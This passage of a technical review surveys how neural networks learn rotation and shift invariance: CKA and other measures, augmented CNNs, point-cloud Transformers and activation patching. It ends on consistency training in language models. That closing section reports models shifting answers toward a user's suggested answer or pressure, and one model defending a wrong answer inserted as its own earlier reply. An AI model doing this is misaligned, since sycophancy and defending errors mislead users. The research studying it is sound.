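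Rotating an image by 180 degrees swaps left and right, so the output rotates with the image and changes sign. For example, right minus left is 5 for a row of pixels (0, 1, 5) and −5 for the reversed row (5, 1, 0). The sign change is a consistent rule, and mutual information detects it even if nobody specifies it in advance. A measure that assumed the features only rotate would give a large error, because every feature would have the wrong sign.

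This test fails when outputs rarely repeat. If every image has unique features, any pairing of originals and copies looks like a perfect one-to-one rule. Schlesinger and colleagues showed this by leaving out the filter and comparing the 65,536 images directly. The true pairs shared all 16 bits, but so did randomly shuffled pairs. Summing the filter outputs by quadrant avoided the problem, because the Laplacian then had only 486 different outputs. The activations of a real network are continuous and high-dimensional, so they almost never repeat.

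### Comparing similarities between images

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity. Take a set of images, subtract the mean from their features, and compute the dot product for every pair of images. This gives a matrix $K$. Do the same for the turned images to get $K'$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|},$$

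which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices. CKA is 1 if they are equal apart from an overall scale. If the features follow a rule that preserves lengths and angles, such as a reordering of units or a change of sign, all dot products stay the same and CKA is exactly 1.

Under that assumption, a value below 1 rules out equivariance. Without it, an equivariant layer can also score below 1. Suppose four images have the features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If a half-turn swaps the two numbers, CKA is 1. If it changes $(a, b)$ into $(3b, a/3)$, two half-turns still restore the original features, but CKA is only 0.72. Multiplying the second feature by 3 would turn this rule into a swap and raise CKA to 1, so the low score reflects only the scale of one unit. Schlesinger and colleagues note that rules in weight-tied networks can always take a length-preserving form, and they assume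 that this is approximately true for augmented networks. On their exactly equivariant features with squares, CKA was 0.74, compared with 0.007 for a version based on the Sobel-X filter.

A perfect CKA score doesn't prove equivariance either. A unit could output the thickness of a digit's strokes when the digit is upright or upside down, and twice the thickness when it lies on its side. If the test starts only from upright digits, a quarter-turn doubles every feature and CKA is 1. But the feature before a turn doesn't determine the feature after it. A feature of 2 could come from an upright digit of thickness 2, which gives 4 after a quarter-turn, or from a sideways digit of thickness 1, which gives 1. If the test instead starts from both upright and sideways digits, with thicknesses of 1 and 2, CKA falls to 0.003.

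Features can get a valid, perfect CKA score without being invariant. A quarter-turn only reorders an image's pixels, so CKA between the raw pixels of the original and rotated images is exactly 1. A layer that copied the image would get the same score. Testing whether a network represents an image the same way in all four orientations also requires an invariance measure, such as the orbit distances of Kvinge and colleagues.

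### Which measures pass a test with a known answer?

Schlesinger and colleagues compared three measures on networks that process clouds of points in a plane. One network was exactly equivariant to rotation by construction. The others were ordinary networks trained with augmentation, trained without it, or not trained. In every column, lower values mean more symmetry.

| Network | Lie-derivative error | LieGG symmetry variance | 1 − CKA |
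|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.37 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| Trained without augmentation | 0.64 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative error ranked the untrained network as the most symmetric and the exactly equivariant one as the least. The equivariant network scored badly because the test used the wrong rule for how its features change when the input rotates. If a pair of features rotates with the input like an arrow in the plane, its rate of change per radian equals its length. Schlesinger and colleagues divide the rate of change by the length of the features, so such a pair scores exactly 1, which probably explains the equivariant network's score of 1.00.

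The untrained network scored well because its output was over 700 times less sensitive to the input than the other networks' outputs. Its features were therefore nearly constant, but not close to zero. If a feature is 100.00 for one orientation and 100.01 for another, and different images also differ by only 0.01, dividing the change by the size of the feature gives 0.0001, while dividing it by the typical difference between images gives 1.

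This comparison is somewhat unfair to Gruver and colleagues. They divide by the number of features instead of their length, and they mostly measured the class scores of trained networks, where "no change" is the right rule. But a nearly constant network would also have a very low error under their definition.

LieGG ranked the networks correctly here, in a version that divides by the strongest response to any transformation to correct for insensitivity. It failed when Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to features that rotate with the input, because it detects only transformations that leave the features unchanged. In that test, an exactly equivariant layer had a symmetry variance of 0.437, compared with 0.00003 for an invariant output.

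### Controls

A single score from any of these measures is hard to interpret. Five comparisons help:

- **An untrained network** with the same architecture shows how much symmetry was there from the start. Sun found that features follow a regular pattern when an object's hue changes, but the pattern was stronger in an untrained network (0.976) than in a trained one (0.868). CKA needs this control especially. In a very wide, fully connected network with random weights, the similarity between two images barely changes when both make a quarter-turn, for the same reason that Gerken and Kessel's kernel is symmetric. Such a network would score close to 1 without having learned anything.
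- **A network trained without augmentation** separates the effect of augmentation from that of ordinary training. On the point clouds, training alone reduced 1 − CKA from 0.460 to 0.042, and augmentation reduced it further to 0.009.
- **A weight-tied network** provides a case where the correct answer is known. A measure that finds no symmetry there, as SEIS and the Lie-derivative error did, cannot establish that an augmented network lacks it.
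- **Shuffled pairs** show what the measure gives by chance. One pairs the features of each image with those of a different image's turned copy. Chance scores can be high when a layer has many more units than there are test images, and Schlesinger and colleagues use a corrected estimate of CKA for this reason.
- **The error from pixel interpolation** matters for all angles other than quarter-turns. Part of any measured asymmetry may come from damage to the image instead of the network.

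The size of the interpolation error depends on the measure. Schlesinger and colleagues estimated it for CKA by comparing digits with their rotated copies, without a network. The value of 1 − CKA was zero for quarter-turns and at most 0.00013 for the other angles they tried, so interpolation hardly affects CKA. But the direct difference between the actual features and the correctly transformed ones was 13% of the features' size for a weight-tied network and a rotation of about 115 degrees. On a perfect grid, the network's design would make this difference zero.

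CKA's tolerance of such damage is also a weakness. When Schlesinger and colleagues kept only some positions of the feature map, the direct error rose from 13% to 22%. Blurring the map beforehand reduced it to 15%. CKA stayed at about 0.999 in all three cases. Shuffled pairs scored 0.07 or less, so the high scores were not due to chance, but a network can score 0.999 and still depart from exact equivariance by more than a fifth of the features' size.

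## What has been found inside augmented networks

A network with an invariant output could become invariant gradually, from the first layer onwards, or only just before the output. Kvinge and colleagues looked for where this happens in ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten weight-tied ones, all trained on digits with random rotations. Each network had six convolutional blocks, and the weight-tied ones shared their filters across rotations of 45 degrees. Both kinds reached over 98% accuracy.

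### Where invariance appears

Kvinge and colleagues compared each block's feature maps for a rotated digit with its rotated feature maps for the original digit. The weight-tied networks were clearly more equivariant than the ordinary ones. Equivariance fell with depth in both kinds of network, and it fell most in the weight-tied ones, perhaps because interpolation errors add up from block to block. Training made almost no difference. No block of the ordinary networks became more equivariant, apart from a small jump at the start.

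The last hidden layer and the class probabilities did become more invariant during training. The ordinary networks also came much closer to the weight-tied ones there than in the convolutional blocks. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the ordinary networks acquire their invariance in the final layers, by some mechanism other than layer-by-layer equivariance. These results would fit a network that recognises each orientation separately and merges the results late, or one whose layers follow a rule that the measure did not include.

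For example, the measure would miss rotated copies of a filter in different channels. Kvinge and colleagues looked for such copies in AlexNets trained on digits. They picked random slices of filters, rotated them by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured the distance to the most similar slice of any other filter. This distance is zero with tied filters. In the other AlexNets it stayed above zero and barely changed during training, with or without augmentation. They call the check preliminary. Because it averages over random slices, it could easily miss a few families of rotated filters among many unrelated ones.

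The learned invariance partly carried over to unfamiliar images. Kvinge and colleagues tested noisy, blurred and inverted digits, handwritten characters from other scripts, and greyscale photographs. The augmented networks' last-layer features were far more invariant than those of untrained networks. The weight-tied networks' features were more invariant still, but by a comparatively small margin. The augmented networks' class probabilities were less invariant than those of the weight-tied networks. So a network's features may keep much of their invariance on unfamiliar images even when the probabilities computed from them lose more. This could explain part of the rapid loss of invariance that Moskalev and colleagues saw, since they measured only probabilities in that test.

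Starting weights and the loss function also affect how invariant the last hidden layer becomes. On overhead photographs of ships, networks that started from ImageNet weights had less rotation-invariant features than networks that started from random weights, possibly because ImageNet objects mostly appear upright. In a separate test with mirror flips, Kvinge and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained with four different methods. SimCLR, whose loss directly compares the features of augmented copies, produced much more invariant features than the other three methods, two of which used labels.

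### Studies that found more equivariance

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, used a measure that allows responses to move between channels. For each channel of the transformed image, they searched all channels of the original for the best match.

They trained a small convolutional network on three versions of MNIST. In the first, all digits were upright. In the second, each digit had one of four orientations but kept its label. In the third, the label also included the orientation, so the network had to distinguish an upright 7 from a sideways one. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, which can look alike after a rotation. Until the late layers, the three networks had about the same rotation equivariance. This agrees with Kvinge and colleagues, even though the new measure would have detected responses that moved to another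 channel.

In the early and middle layers, channels matched other channels much better than they matched themselves. Bruintjes and colleagues conclude that the networks learn rotated versions of a feature in different channels. Some of the difference in match quality comes from the method, because the best of 20 matches is usually better than any particular one. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network would show how much.

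Random crops made a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 more equivariant to shifts in its middle and late layers as well as at the end. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard transformations, had the same effect. Mirror flips had no clear effect, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, slightly reduced equivariance in the middle layers.

Bruintjes and colleagues also found that the intermediate layers of wider networks were less equivariant to shifts, although their final layers were about as invariant as those of narrower networks. Duan and Montúfar's networks likewise had larger errors with more hidden units. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a small network must represent its data more efficiently, which favours reusing features.

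In six pretrained ImageNet models, rotation equivariance in the final layer proved that it can be a poor guide to equivariance in the other layers. The models with the most equivariance in their convolutional or attention layers had the least in the final layer, while those with low equivariance throughout those earlier layers, such as the vision Transformer, had the most.

Lin and colleagues applied SEIS, their correlation-based measure, to ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. They tested the networks with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image's width, and changes of scale of up to 10%. Augmentation with the same transformations raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 from about 0.45 to 0.62, and the invariance score of the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. Both scores hardly changed after the first ten passes through the data. Larger ResNets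 followed the same pattern.

The effect also depends on what the network has to produce. Lin and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of a photograph, a task that requires the network to keep information about position through to the output. In the early layers that reconstruct the picture's layout, augmentation raised equivariance from about 0.44 to 0.63, while invariance remained low.

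Schlesinger and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks, comparing augmented and ordinary networks on recognising images, colouring greyscale pictures, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress. They did ten training runs for each combination of network and dataset. Augmentation raised the last layer's CKA on most tasks, but not on colouring. The researchers suspect that colour depends more on texture than on position. Many textures look similar in every orientation, so a network trained only on upright pictures may already treat them consistently.

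### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Transformation | What counts as equivariance | Where it increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvinge and colleagues | 45° rotations | Each channel turns with the image | No convolutional block; invariance rose near the output |
| Bruintjes and colleagues | 90° rotations | Responses may also change channel | Late layers |
| Bruintjes and colleagues | Shifts of 1 to 16 pixels | Responses may also change channel | Middle and late layers |
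| Lin and colleagues | Small rotations, shifts and changes of scale | Positions may recombine linearly | Deeper layers |
| Schlesinger and colleagues | 90° rotations of images, other angles for point clouds | Features may follow any rule that preserves lengths and angles | Last layer, on most tasks |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different transformations. The gains they report for large rotations are all in late layers, while the gains in middle layers come from shifts and other small changes. A convolutional layer already preserves shifts except at the borders and where it subsamples, so training only has to correct those errors. Equivariance to quarter-turns would require whole families of rotated filters. The changes Lin and colleagues tested are also much milder than a quarter-turn. On a CIFAR image 32 pixels wide, a 5% shift is less than two pixels.

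The measures probably account for some of the rest. Kvinge and colleagues compare feature maps by cosine similarity, which depends on the average activation. The maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have opposite patterns, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. Their correlation, which subtracts the average first, is −1. If training changes the average activation, cosine similarity can therefore miss a change in equivariance or indicate one that didn't happen. In a network that Bruintjes and colleagues examined, scores from cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores from correlation.

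SEIS and CKA are more permissive. A layer can get a higher SEIS score because it retains more information about positions in a form that weighted sums can recover. A higher score does not necessarily mean that the layer processes a rotated image by the same steps as the original image.

### What happens to untransformed images

Augmentation may also change how a network represents untransformed images. He, Williams and Harvey (2026) studied this in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, using 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. They treat a layer's features for these images as a cloud of points, one per image, and compare the clouds of two networks while ignoring differences in position, overall size, rotation and reflection.

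As the augmentation became stronger, the shape of the cloud changed along a smooth path. The path was so regular that a linear model, given only the features of unaltered pictures, could estimate how much noise a network's training images had contained. Different kinds of augmentation changed the shape in different directions. The paths for eight kinds, including rotations of up to 24 degrees, met at average angles of roughly 60 to 81 degrees. Random directions in a space of about a million dimensions are almost always nearly 90 degrees apart, so the effects overlap somewhat.

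When He and colleagues added noise to a patch of each training picture, weak noise changed the features about as much as a new random seed did, and the effect became larger only at a noise level of about 0.2. Comparing one augmented network with one ordinary network can therefore be misleading unless both start from the same weights or the experiment includes several runs.

The changes extended to earlier layers of the network. When training occasionally turned pictures grey, the pictures whose features changed most in an intermediate layer shared simple properties, such as bright backgrounds or diagonal edges. There was no obvious pattern in the last hidden layer. The size of these changes does not measure invariance, because a layer's features can change a great deal without becoming any more symmetric. The results are therefore compatible with Kvinge and colleagues' finding that the convolutional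 blocks gained no equivariance.

### Rotated detectors in an ordinary network

Scores for whole layers can miss a small group of symmetric units. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined units individually and found many transformed copies of the same feature, such as detectors for one curve in different orientations. The networks had no built-in symmetry of this kind, but symmetric weights connected these families of copies.

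The connections matter because having rotated detectors in one layer is not enough. Suppose four units $e_0, \dots, e_3$ detect an edge in four orientations, and four units in the next layer detect corners by computing

$$c_k = 2e_k + e_{k+1},$$

where $e_4$ means $e_0$. A quarter-turn moves the edge responses one place round the circle, so the corner responses move one place too. If one of the four corner detectors used a weight of 3 instead of 2, this would fail, although every edge detector would still have its rotated copies.

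*Curve Circuits* (2021), a related study, tested how well its researchers understood one such family. They used the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier, to work out an algorithm for detecting curves, and then built artificial curve detectors by hand. The artificial detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of curvatures and orientations.

These families show that training can produce approximately tied weights, but not that augmentation is the cause. A photograph of an upright object contains edges and curves in many directions, so a classifier needs detectors for all of them. Such detectors also don't guarantee that the network treats an upright dog and an upside-down dog alike, because later layers may depend on how the parts are arranged.

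A symmetry can also involve many units at once. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) used synthetic images to train autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their input from an internal code. They found that a single matrix could explain how the activations changed as the images rotated. A search only for individual units with rotated partners could miss this kind of rule.

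### How small Transformers handle rotation

The most detailed account of invariance learned from augmentation comes from Santos-Escriche and colleagues. They trained small Transformers, with two blocks and about 51,000 parameters, to classify point clouds. Each cloud in their main dataset, ModelNet10, has 1,024 points from the surface of an object such as a chair or a table. They trained the networks on transformed copies of the clouds, using only an ordinary classification loss, and then looked for the steps that made the network invariant.

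In a Transformer, each point has a feature vector $x_i$. The attention step gives every pair of points a score and turns the scores in each row into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\mathsf T} B\, x_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $B$ is a learned matrix and $d$ is the number of features. Each point then receives a sum of all points' features, including its own, weighted by $a_{ij}$ and multiplied by another learned matrix. A skip connection adds this sum to the point's previous features.

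The inner product of two points depends only on their distances from the origin and the angle between them, so rotating the whole cloud doesn't change it. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the scores are proportional to these inner products, and the attention weights stay the same.

For example, take the points (2, 0) and (1, 1) in a plane and ignore the constant $\sqrt d$. With $B$ equal to the identity, the first point's scores are 4 for itself and 2 for the second point, giving weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A quarter-turn moves the points to (0, 2) and (−1, 1), but the scores are still 4 and 2. If $B$ instead kept only the first coordinate, the scores would be 4 and 2 before the turn and both 0 after it, so the weights would change to 0.5 each.

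The weights in each row are a softmax of the scores, so only the differences between scores, not the exact inner products, have to stay the same under the rotation. They have to do so only for the kinds of objects the network receives.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this in Transformers trained with 16 rotated copies of each object. When new objects were rotated, the attention weights in both blocks stayed almost the same, and training with more copies made them more stable. This is consistent with the explanation, but stable weights alone do not make the answer invariant. Attention uses the weights to sum the points' features, which can still rotate with the object. Later steps have to remove the remaining dependence on orientation, and the rotation measurements do not show how they do so.

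### Subtracting a landmark

Invariance to shifts has a simpler explanation. If every point moves by $t$, subtracting one of the points from all of them removes $t$. For example, points at 1, 4 and 6 on a line become 0, 3 and 5 after subtracting the first. If all three points move by 10, to 11, 14 and 16, the result is still 0, 3 and 5.

The trained Transformers appear to do this in their first block. Attention often concentrated on one point and tended to stay on the same landmark when the cloud moved. The attention output pointed roughly opposite to the features on the skip connection, so adding the two amounted to a subtraction. The attention weights in the second block were then highly invariant.

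Other explanations were possible beforehand. Attention could have subtracted the average position, but then its weights would have been spread evenly over all points. It could have imitated a convolution, but then each point would have attended to its neighbours. The general principle covers both the landmark and the average:

$$(x_i + t) - \sum_j a_{ij}(x_j + t) = x_i - \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$$

This works because the weights add up to 1. It also requires the weights to stay the same when the cloud moves, so attention must first identify the landmark in a way that does not depend on the position of the whole cloud.

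Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested whether the skip connection was necessary by training simplified networks of attention and normalization, with and without skip connections. Only the networks with skip connections learned both the task and the invariance.

This is internal invariance in the sense that shifted copies reach a shared form before the decision. If the subtraction were exact, the network would have the same information for every shifted copy. The trained networks come close to this, although no one programmed them to subtract.

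### Normalizing the scale

Transformers already contain a component that can remove changes of scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a point's features and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the features by a positive number doesn't change the result, except through a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, (1, 3, 5) and (2, 6, 10) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

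The skip connection is a problem because it carries the original features past LayerNorm, so its contribution doubles when the object doubles in size. In the second block, the trained networks reduced this problem by making the attention output much larger than the features on the skip connection. If attention contributes 100 and the skip connection contributes 1, doubling the skip connection's contribution changes the sum from 101 to 102, or by about 1%.

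Simplified networks without skip connections easily became invariant to scale. Their only remaining error came from a constant that the first layer adds to the coordinates, which does not grow with the object. So the component that helps remove a shift makes it harder to remove a change of scale. This may be one reason Transformers have more difficulty learning several symmetries at once.

### Symmetry in the computation but not in the weights

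Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained Transformers to predict quantities that should rotate with the object, such as the surface normal at each point (the direction the surface faces). The attention weights again stayed nearly constant under rotation. The vectors that attention adds together changed, but their inner products stayed approximately the same, as they would if the vectors rotated with the object.

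However, the learned weights did not guarantee this for every possible input. That would require the matrix that produces these vectors to be a multiple of the identity, and in the trained networks it was not. The symmetry therefore seems to hold approximately for the objects in the dataset and their rotated copies, but not for arbitrary points. Later steps in the block were less symmetric, though still more so than when objects were matched at random.

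A network's internal computation can thus be nearly symmetric on familiar data even when its weights are asymmetric. Researchers who looked only for tied weights would miss this symmetry, and they would overestimate how far it extends if they tested only familiar inputs.

### Beyond the training range

If a Transformer subtracts a landmark, it should work on larger shifts than those it was trained on. Santos-Escriche and colleagues checked this by training on small transformations and testing on larger ones.

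| Transformation | Range in training | New range in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Enlargement | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

The objects' coordinates ran from −1 to 1 before the transformations, so the largest shifts moved an object by more than its own width.

The Transformers largely remained invariant in the new ranges. Two other networks of similar size served as comparisons. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also has parts that predict how to align the cloud. All three networks performed well on enlargement. DeepSets did worst on everything else, and its accuracy on larger shifts was close to chance. On rotations, the Transformer was almost as accurate as PointNet despite having no dedicated alignment part. On shifts, it had much smaller invariance errors than PointNet and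 slightly higher accuracy in the new range.

Transformers trained to predict a property of small molecules gave similar results. They largely kept their accuracy on rotations and changes of scale beyond the training range. Shifts were harder, and accuracy on them depended more on the number of augmented copies. Even a mechanism that would work at any distance in theory may be only approximate after training.

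These results contrast with those of Perin and Deny, whose networks failed on a single missing pose. A likely reason is that the inputs differ. A point cloud gives the network coordinates directly, and attention can multiply them to get inner products. With an image, the network gets pixel brightnesses and would first have to work out where the parts of the object are. Perin and Deny's networks included a vision Transformer, so attention alone does not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues also found very low invariance scores, between 0.03 and 0.06, throughout an ordinary vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave images to future work.

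### Symmetries that Transformers learned poorly

The Transformers had much more difficulty with transformations that change angles, such as shears and unequal stretching. Because these can destroy the features that distinguish one class from another, Santos-Escriche and colleagues built a dataset in which the correct labels would stay the same. It contained spheres, rings with one or two holes, separate pairs of spheres, and linked pairs of rings. Stretching a ring, for example, does not remove its hole. The networks still had lower accuracy and larger invariance errors with these transformations than with rotations, even when training included many augmented copies.

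A plausible explanation is that shears can change inner products, which keep attention stable under rotation because rotation preserves them. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an inner product of 0. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first moves them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have an inner product of 1.

On ModelNet10, combinations such as a rotation with a shift were also harder than either transformation alone. If $f$ were exactly invariant to every rotation and every shift, it would also be invariant to one followed by the other. But when invariance is only approximate, small errors can add up. A fixed number of augmented copies also covers the combined transformations more thinly, because rotations and shifts in three dimensions have three degrees of freedom each and their combination has six.

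There was no sign that the networks assigned each symmetry to a separate attention head, one of several attention steps that run in parallel. In one network trained on rotations combined with shifts, the same head was more invariant to both. Extra heads improved the results only slightly.

### Swapping activations and removing units

The evidence for these mechanisms is still mostly observational. Experiments with the simplified networks show that certain components are enough to learn an invariance, or that learning fails without them, but not that the full networks rely on the same steps. Testing that requires changing the activations of a trained network and checking whether the output changes as predicted, which Santos-Escriche and colleagues also leave to future work.

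The standard technique is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as saving a network's activations on one input, writing them over the corresponding activations on another input, and observing the output.

For the rotated digits, one could swap activations between an upright 7 and a sideways 7. In a network without skip connections, swapping an entire layer would be useless, because the later layers would compute what they compute for the other image, and the network outputs "7" for both. A useful test has to replace only some of the units and involve a second digit.

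Suppose that copying one unit's activation from an upright 7 into the network's run on an upright 3 changes the answer to "7". One can then copy the same unit's activation from a sideways 7 into the same run. The answer should again change to "7" if the two orientations share their features, but not if sideways digits use a different unit. In that case, one can test the other unit by copying its activation from a sideways 7 into the run on a sideways 3.

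The table gives invented scores for the class "7" after each swap. The score for "3" is always 6, so any score above 6 for "7" changes the answer.

| Network | Upright 7 into upright 3 | Sideways 7 into upright 3, same unit | Sideways 7 into sideways 3, partner unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 10 | 10 | 10 (same unit) |
| Rotated copies of a detector | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unmatched detectors | 10 | 0 | 8 |

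Only the middle column distinguishes shared features from detectors for each orientation, and only the last distinguishes exact rotated copies from unmatched detectors. The label in the last column is "7" in every case, so the experiment has to record the scores as well as the labels. It also has to cover many digits, because two unmatched detectors can happen to give the same score on one.

A second test is to remove the hidden units that matter most for upright digits, by replacing their activations with their average values. If accuracy falls much more on upright digits than on sideways ones, the network has separate features for them. These features could still be exact rotated copies, so the test would also need to remove the matching units for sideways digits and check whether accuracy falls by the same amounts with the orientations swapped. Removing the same number of random units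 would give a baseline for the drop in accuracy.

Both tests can mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, warns that copied activations may not fit their new context and can put the network in a state that never occurs on real inputs. Removing a circuit may also have no effect if another does the same job. The book recommends combining patching with removing units and with control swaps from unrelated inputs. For digits, a natural control would be to swap activations between two different upright 7s. If that changes the output, a change after swapping between orientations would be weak evidence about rotation.

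No published study seems to have made these swaps between orientations in an augmented network. Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment on AlexNet is the closest in subject, but it corrected a whole layer's features at once, so it could not show whether the network used the same units for both orientations. Interventions on image classifiers are becoming more common for other purposes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), for example, removes the evidence for a visual cue at different depths to find out how long a classifier continues to depend on it.

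The landmark mechanism would be a good place to start, because its effect can be predicted exactly. If the points 1, 4 and 6, with the first as the landmark, are shifted to 11, 14 and 16, the attention step would normally subtract 11. Replacing its output with the output saved from the unshifted points makes the network subtract 1 instead, which gives 10, 13 and 15 and so restores the shift of 10. If the Transformer depends on this subtraction, its predictions should now change with the shift. If they stay the same, some later step must also be removing the shift.

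## The same question in language models

A language model should give the same answer however the question is worded, whatever order the options come in, and whichever option the user prefers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) writes this ideal as $f(x) = f(T(x))$, where $T$ rewords the question. The equation is the same as for rotated digits, and a model can again satisfy it in its outputs without satisfying it internally, but much of the mathematics does not carry over to language models.

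### Which changes should make no difference?

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is the closest match to rotating an image. The 24 orderings of four options form a group, so one can average a model's answers over all of them or build the symmetry into the model, as *Set-LLM* (2025) does. Learning to sort the options into a standard order may be harder. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a Transformer made only of attention layers, in which each word can use only earlier words, cannot learn to undo a reordering, even when the input describes the reordering. The proof does not cover the other kinds of layers that real language models have.

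Paraphrases do not form a group, because some cannot be undone. Replacing "big" with "large" turns "a big house and a large garden" into "a large house and a large garden", but replacing "large" with "big" then gives "a big house and a big garden". Nobody can list every way of asking a question, so there is no complete orbit to train on or average over. Small rewordings can also add up to a change of meaning. Hints of the user's opinion are simpler, since each prompt has one version with the hint and one without, but these two versions are not a group of transformations. The theorems about augmentation with a whole group therefore apply to neither case.

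People can also disagree about whether a change is irrelevant. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's stated belief is evidence, and compares its effect with that of the same belief held by an unnamed third party. Suppose a model gives options A to D the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the user prefers B. If such users are right 40% of the time and pick each wrong option 20% of the time, Bayes' rule doubles the weight of B relative to the others. The probability of B rises to 0.46 and that of A falls to 0.38, so the model should change its answer. The probabilities would stay the same only if the user guessed at random. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) accordingly treats factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than the evidence justifies.

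### How much answers change under rewording

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the correct answer. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the altered question kept the information needed to answer it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost with the worst alteration of each kind.

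| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to any tested model except GPT-5, but another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

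Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. A model can get three of four questions right under each of two wordings but miss a different question each time. *Same Question, Different Answers* found fairly stable averages but many changed answers. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of correctness into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording. If a model answers one question correctly under both wordings and a second under only one of them, the total variance is 0.1875, and 0.125 of that, or two thirds, comes from the wording. In their experiments, the wording's share was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

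These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed even with identical wording. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), responses to the same open-ended prompt had an average similarity of 0.82 across 42 models, compared with 0.78 for responses to paraphrases of it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of the reported prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring that rejects correct answers phrased in unexpected ways.

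How much rewording changes a model's output also depends on the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two subjects to deal with first, such as a dog and a painting left in the rain, and found no reliable shift in their answers when it paraphrased 262 prompts. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), models were only moderately consistent across rewordings of the same case in whether they gave in to a user's pressure. All these studies measured only outputs, so they did not test whether the models are invariant internally.

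### Training against one irrelevant cue

Consistency training takes the idea behind invariance penalties in image networks and applies it to prompts. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) describe an early version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo a question, saved its reasoning and answer, and then added a remark to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They trained the model to give the saved response to the altered prompt. The suggested answer was chosen at random, so in training the remark carried no information about the correct answer.

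The table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it instead shows how often the model changed its answer. The control received the same amount of extra training on prompts without cues.

| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
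| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square beside an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training against one cue reduced the effect of most others, though extra training alone accounts for 5 points of the average 16-point reduction. When the phrasing of the user's remark varied during training, 63% of the effect of the untrained cues remained, compared with 80% when training used only one phrasing.

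The order of the answers is the only cue here that comes from a group, and training did not reduce its effect. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because reordering adds no text for the model to ignore. The model may have learned to disregard remarks that favour an option, which is much narrower than disregarding everything irrelevant. As with image networks, transfer to new cues does not show what computation produces it, and this experiment did not examine activations.

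Later work has also found that transfer to cues not used in training is unreliable. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train two models to resist arguments for a wrong answer. The average effect of five such cues fell in Llama 3.1 8B but not in GPT OSS 20B. GPT OSS 20B became more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its own earlier reply.

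### Matching answers or matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this output training with a method that acts on the inside of the model. Activation training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,t}\big\|h_{l,t}(p_{\text{hint}}) - h^{0}_{l,t}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2,$$

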